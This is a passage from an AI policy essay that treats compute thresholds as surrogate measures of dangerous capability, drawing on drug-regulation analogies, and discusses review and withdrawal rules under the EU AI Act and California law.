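The relationship between the early measurements and the outcome must also be the same in the older records as in the new trial, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. Researchers cannot test these assumptions from the data when no dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome.

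Adding measures makes the second assumption more plausible but does not guarantee it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unmeasured cause of both the early measurements and the outcome can still produce a surrogate paradox. Comparability is probably the harder assumption for AI. An index fitted to 2024 models would describe how benchmark scores related to dangerous capability before developers trained heavily with reinforcement learning, and that relationship may have changed since. Researchers also have too few trials of how much AI actually helps malicious users, so for now they would have to estimate the index's weights using dangerous-capability tests as the outcome.

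Athey and colleagues propose a "library" that records which sets of measures predicted which outcomes across many studies. For AI, such a library could have separate entries for better algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning, since a set that works for one may fail for another.

### Treating a threshold as provisional

Compute resembles the "reasonably likely" surrogates that drug regulators accept for accelerated approval, because scaling laws provide a plausible mechanism but the evidence on dangerous capability is thin. A compute threshold could also be provisional, with the government responsible for confirming that compute predicts dangerous capability.

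Under the duty to confirm, a public testing body would have to measure dangerous capability in models on both sides of the threshold. Developers would tell it each model's compute in confidence. The body would test versions without safeguards, give every model the same token budget, and decide in advance what score counted as dangerous. This work should be under way before the threshold takes effect, just as the FDA can now require confirmatory trials to be under way before granting accelerated approval.

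Reviews would have to be frequent. Heim and Koessler recommended checking whether a threshold needs updating at least every couple of months. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 40% in six months, and at 10× a year by about 70%. A new way of making models should also trigger an immediate review, because evidence from older methods may not apply to it, just as evidence on one class of drug may not apply to the next.

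A good withdrawal rule is harder to write. Suppose the law required the threshold to change if sensitivity fell below 80%. With only ten dangerous models, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%, and a measured 40% has one from about 12% to 74%. These ranges overlap, so the regulator could not reliably distinguish a good filter from a bad one. Under a better rule, if testers confirmed that even one model below the threshold was dangerous, the threshold would automatically fall below that model's compute. If the lower threshold flagged more models than anyone could examine, the rule would add a capability test as a second trigger for models below the old threshold.

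The rule needs a replacement because there might be no filter at all if a compute threshold simply expired, whereas patients who lose a drug can usually go back to an older treatment. Automatic changes also avoid some of the delay that kept Makena on the market for years. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar idea for safety audits, whose level of assurance would drop automatically as a company's systems changed.

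### Who can change the thresholds?

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, which is still 10^25, without a new law. Under Article 51(3), it must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period. But the Act sets no timetable for reviews and does not require the Commission to test models below the threshold.

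The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend its 10^25 FLOP threshold. Heim and Koessler find the second reason confusing, because cheaper chips let more companies reach the threshold but do not make a model trained with that much compute more dangerous. They also criticise the Act for not including better knowledge of which models are risky as a reason.

California's Department of Technology has much less power. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, it must send recommendations to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Only the Legislature can act on them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced that power with the annual report, according to the California State Assembly's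 analysis.

The California Department of Technology has to recommend any changes needed to make the definition apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Anthropic's disclosure gives the department a good reason to recommend a lower threshold or a second trigger. But an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. With efficiency gains of 3× a year, a threshold matched to a particular capability today would be about three times too high by then.
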